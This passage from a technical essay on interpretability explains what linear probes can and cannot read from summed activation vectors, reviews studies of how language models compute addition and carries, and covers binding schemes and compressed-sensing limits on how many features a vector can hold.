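The total is *additive*: each part contributes its own amount, whatever the others are. Every linear readout of summed copies has this property. Suppose the vector holds copies of two inputs a and b, so that x = f(a) + g(b), where f and g may turn a number into a vector in any way at all. For a probe vector w,

w·x = w·f(a) + w·g(b)

which is some number that depends on a plus some number that depends on b.

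Whether a + b is even doesn't have this form. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be what a contributes to the reading when it is 0 and when it is 1, and let v₀ and v₁ be the same for b.

| a | b | a + b | Even? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | u₀ + v₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | u₀ + v₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | u₁ + v₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | u₁ + v₁ |

The readings for the two even cases add up to u₀ + u₁ + v₀ + v₁, and so do the readings for the two odd cases. If a threshold separated the even cases from the odd cases, the two sums would differ. They are equal, so no such threshold exists, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

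The total can also be read from the same vector. Each of the two parts contributes 0 or 1, so the four combinations give readings of 0, 1, 1 and 2. One neuron is then enough to compute parity from the total T, because T − 2·max(0, T − 1) equals 0, 1 and 0 for totals of 0, 1 and 2. If the network adds this result to x along a new direction, parity is linearly readable from then on.

The last digit of a sum runs into the same obstacle. Let a and b each be 0 or 5. The last digits of the four sums are 0, 5, 5 and 0, which is the parity pattern again. The 100 possible pairs of digits divide into 25 such squares, each made by pairing a digit with the one five away from it. A linear probe that computes one score per possible digit and picks the highest must fail at least once in every square, because the difference between two scores is itself an additive reading. From copies of the two digits alone,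 it can therefore get at most 75 per cent of last digits right. (Limits of this kind supply one of the controls that Shalev Merin uses to tell computed values from copies.)

A linear probe can detect a carry more easily than it can read the last digit of a + b. The carry depends only on whether the total reaches 10, so the probe can add its readings of a and b and apply a threshold, provided the vector's copies of a and b are precise enough. Finding a carry with a linear probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model computed the sum than finding the last digit.

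### Column sums and carries

School addition goes column by column from the right. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes each step as adding the column's digits and the incoming carry, writing the last digit of the result, and passing the rest on as the next carry. A language model writes its answer from the left, so it needs the carry into a column before it has written the columns that produce that carry.

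In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. They trained linear probes for several quantities on the final-layer activation vector from which the model predicts the fifth digit of the answer. The "column sum" below excludes the incoming carry.

| Quantity | What reading it from copies would take | Accuracy |
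|---|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | computation | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | computation | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry (0, 1 or 2) | thresholds on a weighted total | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | computation | 94.9% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | computation | 82.4% |

The 98.6 per cent for the column sum is well above the 75 per cent that copies of the digits alone would allow. That ceiling still applies with three numbers because, for any fixed third digit, the other two form the same squares. But the model is about to write the answer digit, and the column digit equals the answer digit minus the carry, so the probe may partly be calculating the column digit from those two. Wen and colleagues decoded the full column sum, from 0 to 27, with a small neural network and reached 89 per cent accuracy on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. With similar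 decoders at every layer, accuracy for the digits stayed close to chance until layer 24 of 36 and then rose abruptly.

The carry into a column is the whole-number part of what Wen and colleagues call the *carry potential*, which is a tenth of the column sum to the right, plus a hundredth of the next one, and so on. In 147 + 293, the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40. In 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a small error could push it below 1 and lose the carry.

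The model's mistakes cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reproduced this pattern well, and it would push a carry potential of 1.02 below 1 about a third of the time. The fitted standard deviation rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five. The carry was also the weaker of the two signals. Combining the decoded column digit with the true carry gave 96.0 per cent correct digits, while combining the true column digit with the decoded carry gave 90.5 per cent.

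In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found the same kind of failure in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which struggled with the first digit of sums like 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9. They attribute this to the models looking only one column ahead. Consistent with that, linear probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the hundreds digit, read that digit with high accuracy but never exceeded 24 per cent for the units digit at any layer. In Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit number as a single token, probes could read all three digits at that point. The digits of a total that an activation vector contains seem to depend a good deal on what the model has to write next.

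In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) applied linear probes across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also at the last token of the prompt. By layer 19 of 32, the probes identified carries almost perfectly and could pick out the whole sum from ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509. Accuracy on the separate digits of the result became high and stable only after about layer 28. This order roughly fits the distinction between additive and computed composites, since a precise total is enough to determine a carry or a position among ten neighbouring sums. The hundreds digit is an exception, because it also needs only thresholds on the total but came late with the other digits.

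Whether a digit can be decoded also depends on the form of the probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested probes for the hundreds digit of three-digit sums, using Gemma 2 2B's activations at the equals sign. A probe that computed one weighted sum of the activations and rounded it to the nearest digit failed at every layer. A probe with a separate weighted sum for each digit exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in the last few layers, both for the digit the model would write and for the correct one. So did a probe that decoded the digit as an angle on a circle.

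### Numbers as helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark's account also centers on circles. They describe the vector for a number n with nine coordinates. One is n itself, which gives its position on a line. The other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, which n goes around once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire gives the example of the number 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5 and at 7 on the circle of period 10.

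Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this description by intervention. They ran a model on a different problem, such as a′ + b in place of a + b, inserted the fitted helix for a at the a′ token, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score by 7.2 at the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the real activation vector and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms.

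At the last token they modelled GPT-J's activation vector as

helix(a) + helix(b) + helix(a + b)

which puts both parts and their total in one vector. The three terms don't arrive together. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, bring in the helices for a and b, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer.

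Before that middle step, the vector holds only the sum of two copies. Their positions on the line already add up to a + b, but their positions on the circles don't combine that way. On the circle of period 2, the cosine is 1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. Adding the cosines for two numbers gives 2 if both are even, −2 if both are odd and 0 otherwise, so the cases with an even total lie at both ends and no threshold separates them from the rest. The cosine for a + b is the *product* of the two. For the other circles, the rule is

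cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which also needs products. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use identities like this one but could not isolate the calculation, and their evidence for helix(a + b) was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues located the step in that Llama model in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and looked for small subspaces of the last token's activation vector that each behave like one quantity. If a subspace holds the starting month, replacing its contents with those from another prompt should change the answer as if the starting month had changed. Just before the neurons of layer 18 act, such replacements worked more than 95 per cent of the time for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after those neurons act, success for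 the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and replacing the result worked nearly every time. They found the same switch at the same layer for plain addition.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, compute the sum. They form separate groups for different periods, so one group computes whether the sum is even while another computes its last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* instead attributes the even-or-odd calculation mainly to the attention layers and reports that the neurons approximate the size of the answer, so these roles may vary between models.

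The model also uses these neurons to answer questions about months. For example, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases.

Feucht and colleagues describe the operands as "consumed" at layer 18, meaning that later layers no longer rely on them. But the neurons add their output to the running vector, so unless they also write the negatives of the two copies, the operands stay in the vector alongside the total.

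## What a plain sum loses: pairing, repetition and order

A vector can hold every one of its parts, and even their total, without showing how the parts belong together. Suppose a network represents a picture of a red apple and a green pear by adding four codes:

x = red + apple + green + pear

If the codes are linearly independent, a decoder can recover all four properties exactly. But a picture of a green apple and a red pear has the same four, so it produces the same vector, and no decoder can tell the two pictures apart. More dimensions wouldn't help, because the two sums would still be identical.

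*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the problem with these two fruits and traces it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. It is usually called the *superposition catastrophe*, where "superposition" means summing. It can happen even when there are far fewer features than dimensions, so it isn't caused by having too many features for the vector to hold.

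Repeated items cause similar trouble. The linguist Ray Jackendoff used the sentence "The little star's beside a big star" to ask how a brain could represent two stars at once. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, points out that star + star is only 2 star. In the linear model this is one feature with the value 2, which keeps the count and loses the two individuals. Adding the codes for "little" and "big" doesn't attach either size to either star. (By Gayler's informal count, Jackendoff's full analysis of this short sentence has about 130 items and 160 relations between them.)

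Addition also ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum. All three problems can be solved by changing the codes before adding them, so that "apple" has a different code when the apple is red or when the word comes third. An operation that does this is called *binding*.

### A separate code for every combination

The simplest fix is to give each combination its own random code. The picture is then encoded as red-apple + green-pear, an ordinary sum of two codes. With k objects, the readings have the usual spread of √(k/d).

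Giving each combination its own code requires a large dictionary. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) describes the shapes in a set of visual puzzles by 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions, which makes 6,600 combinations. Another attribute with ten values would make 66,000. Unrelated codes also hide what the objects have in common. The code for red-apple overlaps no more with the code for red-pear than with the code for green-pear, so what a network learns about red apples doesn't carry over to red pears.

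The other schemes avoid this by computing the code for a combination from the codes of its parts.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, binds a *role*, such as "subject of the sentence", to its *filler*, such as "Jack", by multiplying every entry of the role's code by every entry of the filler's code. The full representation is the sum of the results for all role-filler pairs.

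In the fruit example, let the colours be the roles, with red = (1, 0) and green = (0.6, 0.8), the same overlapping directions that "cat" and "happy" had earlier. Let apple = (1, 0) and pear = (0, 1). Each product then has four entries, which we can arrange in two rows, one for each entry of the fruit's code.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| apple × red | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| pear × green | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
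| **Red apple and green pear** | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| apple × green | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| pear × red | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **Green apple and red pear** | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

The two pictures now have different vectors. We can find which fruit is red by taking the dot product of each row with the probe vector for red, which is (1, −0.75), the same as for "cat". In the first picture, row 1 gives 1 and row 2 gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the code for apple. The probe vector for green, (0, 1.25), gives (0, 1), the code for pear. In the second picture, the same two probe vectors give pear for red and apple for green.

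Smolensky calls this *exact unbinding*. Like exact recovery from a plain sum, it needs linearly independent codes, so there must be at least one role dimension for each role in use. A method that needs less computation uses the role's own code as the probe vector. With red = (1, 0), the first picture then gives (1, 0.6), which is apple plus 0.6 of pear. Smolensky calls the unwanted part the *intrusion* of one role into another. For role codes of equal length, the intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between them.

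With random role codes, intrusions are small but accumulate. Smolensky calculated how many bindings a vector can hold before the expected total size of the intrusions equals the size of the correct filler. This limit grows with the square root of the number of role dimensions, and is about 41 bindings for 1,000 dimensions. He notes that this estimate is very conservative because it ignores how intrusions partly cancel each other. By the √(k/d) rule, the noise doesn't become as large as the signal until there are about 1,000 bindings.

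The drawback is that the product gets much longer with each code added. Two codes of 1,000 entries have a product with a million entries, and binding a third code of that length makes a billion. Shorter codes reduce this problem, and they can work because the overlap between two products is the overlap between the roles times the overlap between the fillers. Random codes of 32 entries typically overlap by 0.18, but their products, with 1,024 entries, overlap by only 0.18² ≈ 0.03 if they share neither role nor filler. The products for red apple and red pear still overlap by 0.18 because they share the colour.

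### Multiplication that keeps the size

Gayler's preferred scheme multiplies matching entries only, so a bound pair has as many entries as each of its parts. The arithmetic is easiest if the entries of the codes are +1 and −1 and we divide every dot product by d, so that a code's dot product with itself is 1. Multiplying a code by itself then gives a vector of ones, and each code undoes its own binding. For our picture,

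s = red∗apple + green∗pear

red∗s = apple + red∗green∗pear

The last term is a pattern of +1s and −1s that resembles no code in the dictionary, so it acts as noise. In 1,000 dimensions, the reading for apple centers on 1 with a spread of 0.03, while the reading for every other fruit centers on 0 with a spread of about 0.045. Choosing the fruit with the largest reading, a step called *clean-up*, recovers the apple. With k bound pairs, the spread is again about √(k/d), so the capacity figures for plain sums also apply here, provided the bound pairs are unrelated.

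Binding also removes false combinations. Probing the plain sum with red + pear gives 2, the same as probing it with red + apple. Probing s with the bound code red∗pear gives about 0. Hersche and colleagues call these false combinations "ghosts" and show the same effect with a red square and a blue triangle.

They trained an image network to output sums of such products and used it to solve Raven's matrices, which are abstract reasoning puzzles, with 87.7 per cent accuracy on one standard set. Its 512-dimensional vectors represented all 6,600 combinations. But the network could not recognise an object whose combination of attributes was missing from its training. This seems to happen because the products keep combinations apart. The product for a red pear barely overlaps with the product for a red apple, so training on one does little to help the network recognise the other. A scheme that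 mixed multiplication with addition raised accuracy on objects with unseen combinations to as much as 72 per cent.

Tony Plate's scheme, *holographic reduced representations*, also keeps the size fixed. It uses *circular convolution*, which Kleyko and colleagues describe in their survey as squeezing the tensor product back into d entries. Entry j of the result is

zⱼ = b₀aⱼ + b₁aⱼ₋₁ + b₂aⱼ₋₂ + …

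where an index that falls below zero wraps around to the end. For codes with three entries this gives

(a₀b₀ + a₂b₁ + a₁b₂, a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₂b₂, a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂)

The result contains all nine products of the tensor scheme, added in groups of three. Unbinding uses circular correlation, which is the same operation with the entries of one code in reverse order. This isn't a perfect inverse for Plate's codes, which have normally distributed entries. Unbinding even a single pair adds noise about as long as the code itself, although in 1,000 dimensions that noise typically changes the reading of a wrong candidate by only about 0.03. Codes whose frequency components all have the same size avoid this noise, but the noise from other pairs in the sum remains.

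### When the bound pairs get mixed up

Binding a colour to a fruit doesn't always settle which properties belong to which object. Gayler gives the example of a little star and a red star:

little∗star + red∗star = (little + red)∗star

This vector could equally describe one little red star. Smolensky found a similar ambiguity with pairs of letters. If each letter is bound to its position, adding the vectors for "ab" and "cd" gives the same result as adding those for "ad" and "cb". Binding each first letter to the letter after it, instead of to a position, removes the ambiguity in this case.

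Gayler's solution is to bind everything about one object to a code for that object. The little star becomes

frame1∗(is-a∗star + size∗little)

and the red star has a different frame code. To avoid storing a supply of frame codes, Gayler computes each one from the object's own description, by shuffling the entries of the description. Two stars with identical descriptions would still get identical codes and add up to twice the same vector. Gayler thinks this is reasonable, and it does seem right that a representation can only separate two stars if it includes something in which they differ, such as their position.

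### Order by shuffling

A *permutation* moves the entries of a vector to new places according to a fixed rule, for example by shifting each entry one place along. Write ρ for a permutation, and ρ² for doing it twice. Then "man bites dog" can be

man + ρ(bites) + ρ²(dog)

while "dog bites man" is dog + ρ(bites) + ρ²(man). To read the third word, undo the permutation twice. The result is the code for "dog" plus two scrambled codes, which act as noise. In 1,000 dimensions, the words in the dictionary that aren't in the sentence read 0 with a spread of about 0.055.

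Permutation adds no dimensions, and undoing it adds no noise of its own. It also distinguishes repeated items, so the two a's in "aba" get different codes, a and ρ²(a). Multiplication schemes lose order because a∗b equals b∗a, but permuting the second factor can restore it, since a∗ρ(b) differs from b∗ρ(a).

### A probe for "red" where there is no red feature

These schemes change what we can conclude from a successful probe. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, which people often confuse. *Composition* represents an object by several features that can combine freely, such as a colour and a shape. *Superposition* represents more features than there are neurons. Olah compares the two using on/off neurons and an example of coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

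With four colours and four shapes there are 16 kinds of object. A code could use

- 16 neurons, one for each combination;
- 8 neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape (composition);
- 4 neurons, with a different on-off pattern for each combination (superposition).

A linear probe can detect "red" in the 16-neuron code without error by putting a weight of 1 on the four neurons for red objects and 0 on the rest. Yet Olah argues that we shouldn't think of this code as having a "red" feature, because nothing in it marks the four red objects as alike.

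A linear probe on the 16 neurons can pick out any of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible groups of objects. It can pick out black circles together with white triangles as easily as red things, so its success with red doesn't show that red is represented in any special way.

The 8-neuron code is more restrictive. A linear probe can read "red" from it, but can't pick out black circles and white triangles while rejecting white circles and black triangles, because the four cases form the same pattern as the parity table. This suggests comparing a probe for "red" in a real network with probes for arbitrary groups of objects. If the arbitrary probes do as well, the "red" probe is poor evidence of a separate feature.

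A code made by binding can also pass the "red" test. Probing s with the plain code for red gives about 0, since red∗apple is nearly orthogonal to red. But we can build a different probe by adding up red∗apple, red∗pear and so on for a list of 20 fruits. In 1,000 dimensions, this probe gives about 1 when one fruit is red, with noise of only about 0.2 when there are two fruits in the picture. The color is therefore linearly readable even though no term of s is the red code.

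On the 4-neuron code, linear probes fail for most colours and shapes. Olah describes this as a trade-off. Eight on-off neurons have 256 possible states, and eight features that combine freely use all of them. If only one item ever occurred at a time, the same neurons could represent 256 items, but decoding them would require a non-linear readout. With sparse features, the neurons can represent more than eight features and still allow some combinations, because most combinations hardly ever occur and the unused states are free for other features.

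### Pairing errors in a vision-language model

Models that handle both images and text are known to attach properties to the wrong objects. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) looks for the cause in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Many larger systems use CLIP to process images. The paper uses Grad-CAM, which shows which regions of an image raise the score for a given text.

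One of their images contained a red square and a green circle. For "a green circle", the heat map highlighted the green circle. For "a green square", which wasn't in the image, it was split between the two shapes. A plain sum would behave similarly, because each shape has one of the two properties. However, this is a single example, and a heat map doesn't show how the model stores the properties.

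Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then examined 24,576 neurons using 500 artificial images of coloured shapes. They ranked the images by how strongly each neuron responded and counted the features in the top 30. Some neurons responded to more than one feature, such as one in the sixteenth block of layers that preferred both circles and squares. Pairs of features that shared more of the 1,000 most selective neurons tended to have closer average vectors and more classification errors, though the researchers call the correlation weak.

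They conclude that superposition is a key bottleneck for pairing objects with their attributes, but the evidence doesn't really support that. The classification errors measure how often an image lies closest to the average for the wrong feature, so they reflect failures to tell features apart rather than failures to pair them. Pairing can also fail without shared neurons. The 8-neuron code gives every colour and shape its own neuron, yet it can't distinguish a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle.

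### Are recoverable parts real parts?

Smolensky developed tensor products partly to answer a philosophical attack on neural networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that creatures that can think "Jack loves Jill" can generally also think "Jill loves Jack". This is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, since both thoughts use the same symbols and the same sentence structure. They argued that neural networks either can't explain it or can explain it only by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the real explanation is the symbols.

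In the tensor scheme, "Jack loves Jill" is

Jack × subject + loves × verb + Jill × object

A network that can form this sum from its role and filler codes can also form the sum for "Jill loves Jack". Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that the terms of such a sum are not parts in the sense that matters. When someone writes "Jack loves Jill", the word "Jack" is on the page and can have effects of its own. But a network holding the sum has only one pattern of activity. The code for Jack is only a term in our description of that pattern, so it can't cause anything.

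Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, discusses a related objection, that a vector has no unique set of parts. The vector (3, 4) is (1, 1) + (2, 3) and also (3, 0) + (0, 4). Guarini replies that sentences have the same problem. A symbol system must be built to split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a network can likewise be built to split its vectors in one way.

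Smolensky's 1990 paper offers a similar defence. It proves that unbinding is exact under certain conditions and describes a simple network that does it. Activating the probe vector for a role produces the pattern for its filler on another set of units. The fillers are therefore available to later processing even though none of them is present separately. Smolensky expected that networks wouldn't need to extract the fillers first and would work on the whole pattern at once, with symbols serving as a useful description of what the processing achieves. He later suggested that the structure encoded in the vectors can explain behaviour without being one of its causes. Fodor rejected this too in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

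Tim van Gelder took up the question in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), and in an article the following year he distinguished two ways a whole can have parts. In *concatenative* compositionality, the parts appear unchanged inside the whole, as words do in a sentence. *Functional* compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them. Tensor products are compositional only in the functional sense. On this view, Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the parts aren't literally present, but wrong to think that a structured representation requires them to be.

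They also argued, in a passage Guarini quotes, that a network could be wired so that it can represent "Jack loves Jill" only if it can represent "Jill loves Jack". But it could just as well be wired so that the first ability depends on being able to represent some unrelated thought. They concluded that neural networks in general don't explain why thought is systematic. Guarini answers that "neural networks in general" is too broad a category, and that systematicity is built into the tensor scheme. That seems right about the scheme, but it doesn't explain why a brain or a trained network would have adopted it. Not everyone accepts the counterexamples. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but defends their conclusion against both Smolensky and van Gelder.

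We can partly answer the causal objection for activation vectors. The next layer usually begins with weighted sums, and w·(a + b) = w·a + w·b. If we swap Jack's term for another person's, the input to the next layer changes by exactly the difference between the two terms, so a part can have an effect without having a place of its own. But the same equation holds for every other way of splitting the vector, including meaningless ones. We have better reason to think a particular set of parts is real if later layers respond to each part in the same way whatever it is combined with. Testing this requires experiments that change one part inside a working network.

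## How many parts fit: limits for linear and non-linear decoders

A bound pair takes up as much room in a sum as a plain code, so every scheme so far has the same limit. When random codes are read with dot products, the noise grows like √(k/d). This leaves open whether better directions or a better decoder could fit more parts into the same vector.

Suppose there are m features, k of them are active, and every feature value lies between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues ask how large the dimension d must be for some set of representation vectors and some decoder to recover every feature's value to within an error ε, whichever k features are active and whatever their values. They find that d has to grow roughly in proportion to k if any decoder is allowed, and nearly in proportion to k² if only linear probes are.

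This is a *worst-case* guarantee because it must hold whichever k features are active, so a single combination that fails violates it. The running example below has a million features, of which 100 are active. All logarithms are natural.

### Recovery by any decoder

By the compressed sensing rule given earlier, x has only one explanation with at most k active features if every set of 2k representation vectors is linearly independent. For random directions, *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives the number of dimensions needed as 2k + 1, which is 201 in the running example. But finding the explanation generally means trying one set of features after another, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million.

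Basis pursuit avoids the search by picking the feature values that reproduce x with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane, the values that produce (2, 0) are (2 + t, t, t) for any t. The sum |2 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns (2, 0, 0), the sparsest explanation. It fails on (0, 1, 1), whose absolute values sum to 2, because (−1, 0, 0) produces the same vector with a sum of 1.

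Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, found a condition under which basis pursuit always succeeds. If the representation vectors were orthogonal and of length 1, the squared length of x would equal the sum of the squared feature values. The *restricted isometry property* asks for this only approximately, and only for sparse sums. Its constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

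(1 − δₛ)(z₁² + … + zₘ²) ≤ |x|² ≤ (1 + δₛ)(z₁² + … + zₘ²)

whenever at most s features are active. The three vectors in the plane have δ₂ = 0.5, but δ₃ = 1, because all three together can add up to zero.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, any 2k representation vectors are linearly independent, so x has only one explanation with at most k active features. Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stronger condition, and δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1/4 is enough. The proof resembles Khodak's argument about word counts. It constructs a vector w whose dot product with a feature's vector is 1 if the feature is active with a positive value, −1 if it is active with a negative value, and strictly between −1 and 1 if it is inactive. Any other explanation of x then has a larger sum of absolute feature values.

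Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once d reaches a constant times k log(m/k). This expression is close to the logarithm of the number of possible active sets. In the running example, k ln(m/k) is 921, and the natural logarithm of the number of sets, 10⁴⁴², is about 1,018. The vector has to be different for each set, and at finite precision each dimension can hold only a limited amount of information.

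In principle, 201 dimensions are enough instead of 921, but this assumes that x is an exact sum of at most k features, and a real activation vector probably also contains many weak contributions. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) covers *stable* recovery, in which the total error is at most a constant times what the best k-feature description leaves out. It proves that stable recovery requires order k log(m/k) dimensions, even if the encoder may choose its directions at random and only has to succeed with high probability. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the bound also applies to decoders with unlimited computing power, because it is purely information-theoretic.

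"Order" hides a constant, which can be large. Donoho and Tanner worked out the constants for basis pursuit with random directions when m is much larger than d:

- d ≈ 2k ln(m/d) is enough for nearly all sets of k active features, which gives about 1,330 dimensions in the running example;
- d ≈ 2ek ln(m/(d√π)), where e ≈ 2.718, is enough for all of them, which gives about 2,870. (At moderate sizes this second formula is somewhat too optimistic.)

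Earlier proofs gave much weaker guarantees. With half as many dimensions as features, Candes and Tao's theorem guarantees recovery when up to 0.023 per cent of the features are active. In their experiments, recovery still worked at about 17 per cent, roughly 700 times as many.

### What fixed linear probes need

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every x. A linear probe uses the same weights each time, and Garg and colleagues show that order k² log m dimensions are then enough. Their proof uses the random codes from before:

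1. Give each feature a code with entries of ±1/√d, and use the code as its own probe vector.
2. The reading for feature i is its value zᵢ plus at most k overlaps, each multiplied by a value between −1 and 1. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the interference is smaller than k × ε/k = ε.
3. An overlap is a sum of d random terms of ±1/d. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
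4. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of codes, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). This is less than 1 when d > 4 ln m/μ², so some dictionary has no overlap above μ.

Putting μ = ε/k into the last step gives

d = 4k² ln m/ε²

For a fixed k and ε, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten active features out of a million (k = 10) and an allowed error of 0.5 (ε = 0.5), the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions, or 45 features per dimension. With 100 active features it gives 2.2 million dimensions, which is useless because a million are enough to give every feature its own axis.

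Step 2 is pessimistic, since it assumes that all k overlaps could shift the reading in the same direction. Arguments based on the largest overlap are also pessimistic for basis pursuit, because they guarantee recovery for only about √d active features. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* gives an example in which restricted isometry covers about d/(log m)⁶ active features, far more than √d once d is large enough. So the √d limit for basis pursuit was a weakness of the proof. Shi and colleagues point out that linear probes needed a separate lower bound to rule out the possibility that their square-root limit was also a weakness of the proof.

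### Why k² is almost unavoidable

The lower bound of Garg and colleagues allows any representation vectors and any linear probes. For m large enough compared with k, it requires d to be at least a constant times

(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

The proof uses an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ, the response of feature i's probe to feature j. Accurate recovery puts two conditions on this table. First, each diagonal entry must be within ε of 1, because the reading for a feature must be accurate when only that feature is active. Second, no row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. If row i did, at least k of those entries would have the same sign, and activating those k features together would move the reading for feature i by more than ε.

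The table also has rank at most d (at most d of its rows are linearly independent) because its entries are dot products of d-dimensional vectors. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is below the bound, any group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then gives the minimum number of interfering pairs. The arrangement with the fewest pairs sorts the features into clusters of about 4k + 1, or 401 in the running example, and features interfere only within their cluster. Each feature then belongs to about 4k interfering pairs. A pair may disturb only one of its two probes, so the average probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features, which violates the second condition.

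With the constant set to one, the formulas give 20,000 dimensions for linear probes in the running example and about 920 for a decoder of any kind, a ratio of k/ln k, or about 22. These numbers illustrate how the formulas grow and aren't real requirements, because the theorem doesn't cover any useful error in this example. It assumes that the allowed error ε is greater than √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 here, while a decoder that always answers 0 has an error of at most 1. With 100 active features and an allowed error of 0.5, the theorem starts to apply at about 20 million features, and its constant is still unknown.

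### Which vectors have to be nearly orthogonal

The proof never uses the angle between two representation vectors. Only the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ affect a reading, so a feature's representation vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' *probe* vectors. The overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy" were a small example, and Garg and colleagues show how large the overlap can get.

Start with nearly orthogonal codes cᵢ of length 1, and choose two more directions a\* and b\* of length 1 that are orthogonal to each other and to all the codes. Let

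aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b\*

The added pieces cancel out of every reading, because bᵢ·aⱼ = cᵢ·cⱼ. The probes therefore work exactly as well as before. Yet any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, an angle of only 26 degrees, and so do any two probe vectors. A feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of 0.1 and are nearly at right angles. (The construction in the paper needs a\* and b\* to be only nearly orthogonal to the codes.)

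The shared piece 3a\* also makes the total of the feature values readable, because the dot product of x with a\* is exactly three times that total. The individual readings stay unchanged.

This arrangement is sensitive to noise. The probe vectors have length √10 ≈ 3.2, so random noise in x changes the readings 3.2 times as much as it would with probes of length 1. Garg and colleagues prove that this kind of geometry needs long vectors. If no vector is longer than 1 and the allowed error shrinks to zero, each probe vector has to line up with its own representation vector, and the representation vectors of different features have to become orthogonal. So the angles between measured feature directions are weak evidence about how well a network can read the features, unless the probes and the lengths are also known.

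### Adding a bias and an activation function

Like a linear probe, a neuron computes a weighted sum, but it also adds a constant, the bias, and passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This can cut off small readings, which might remove the interference.

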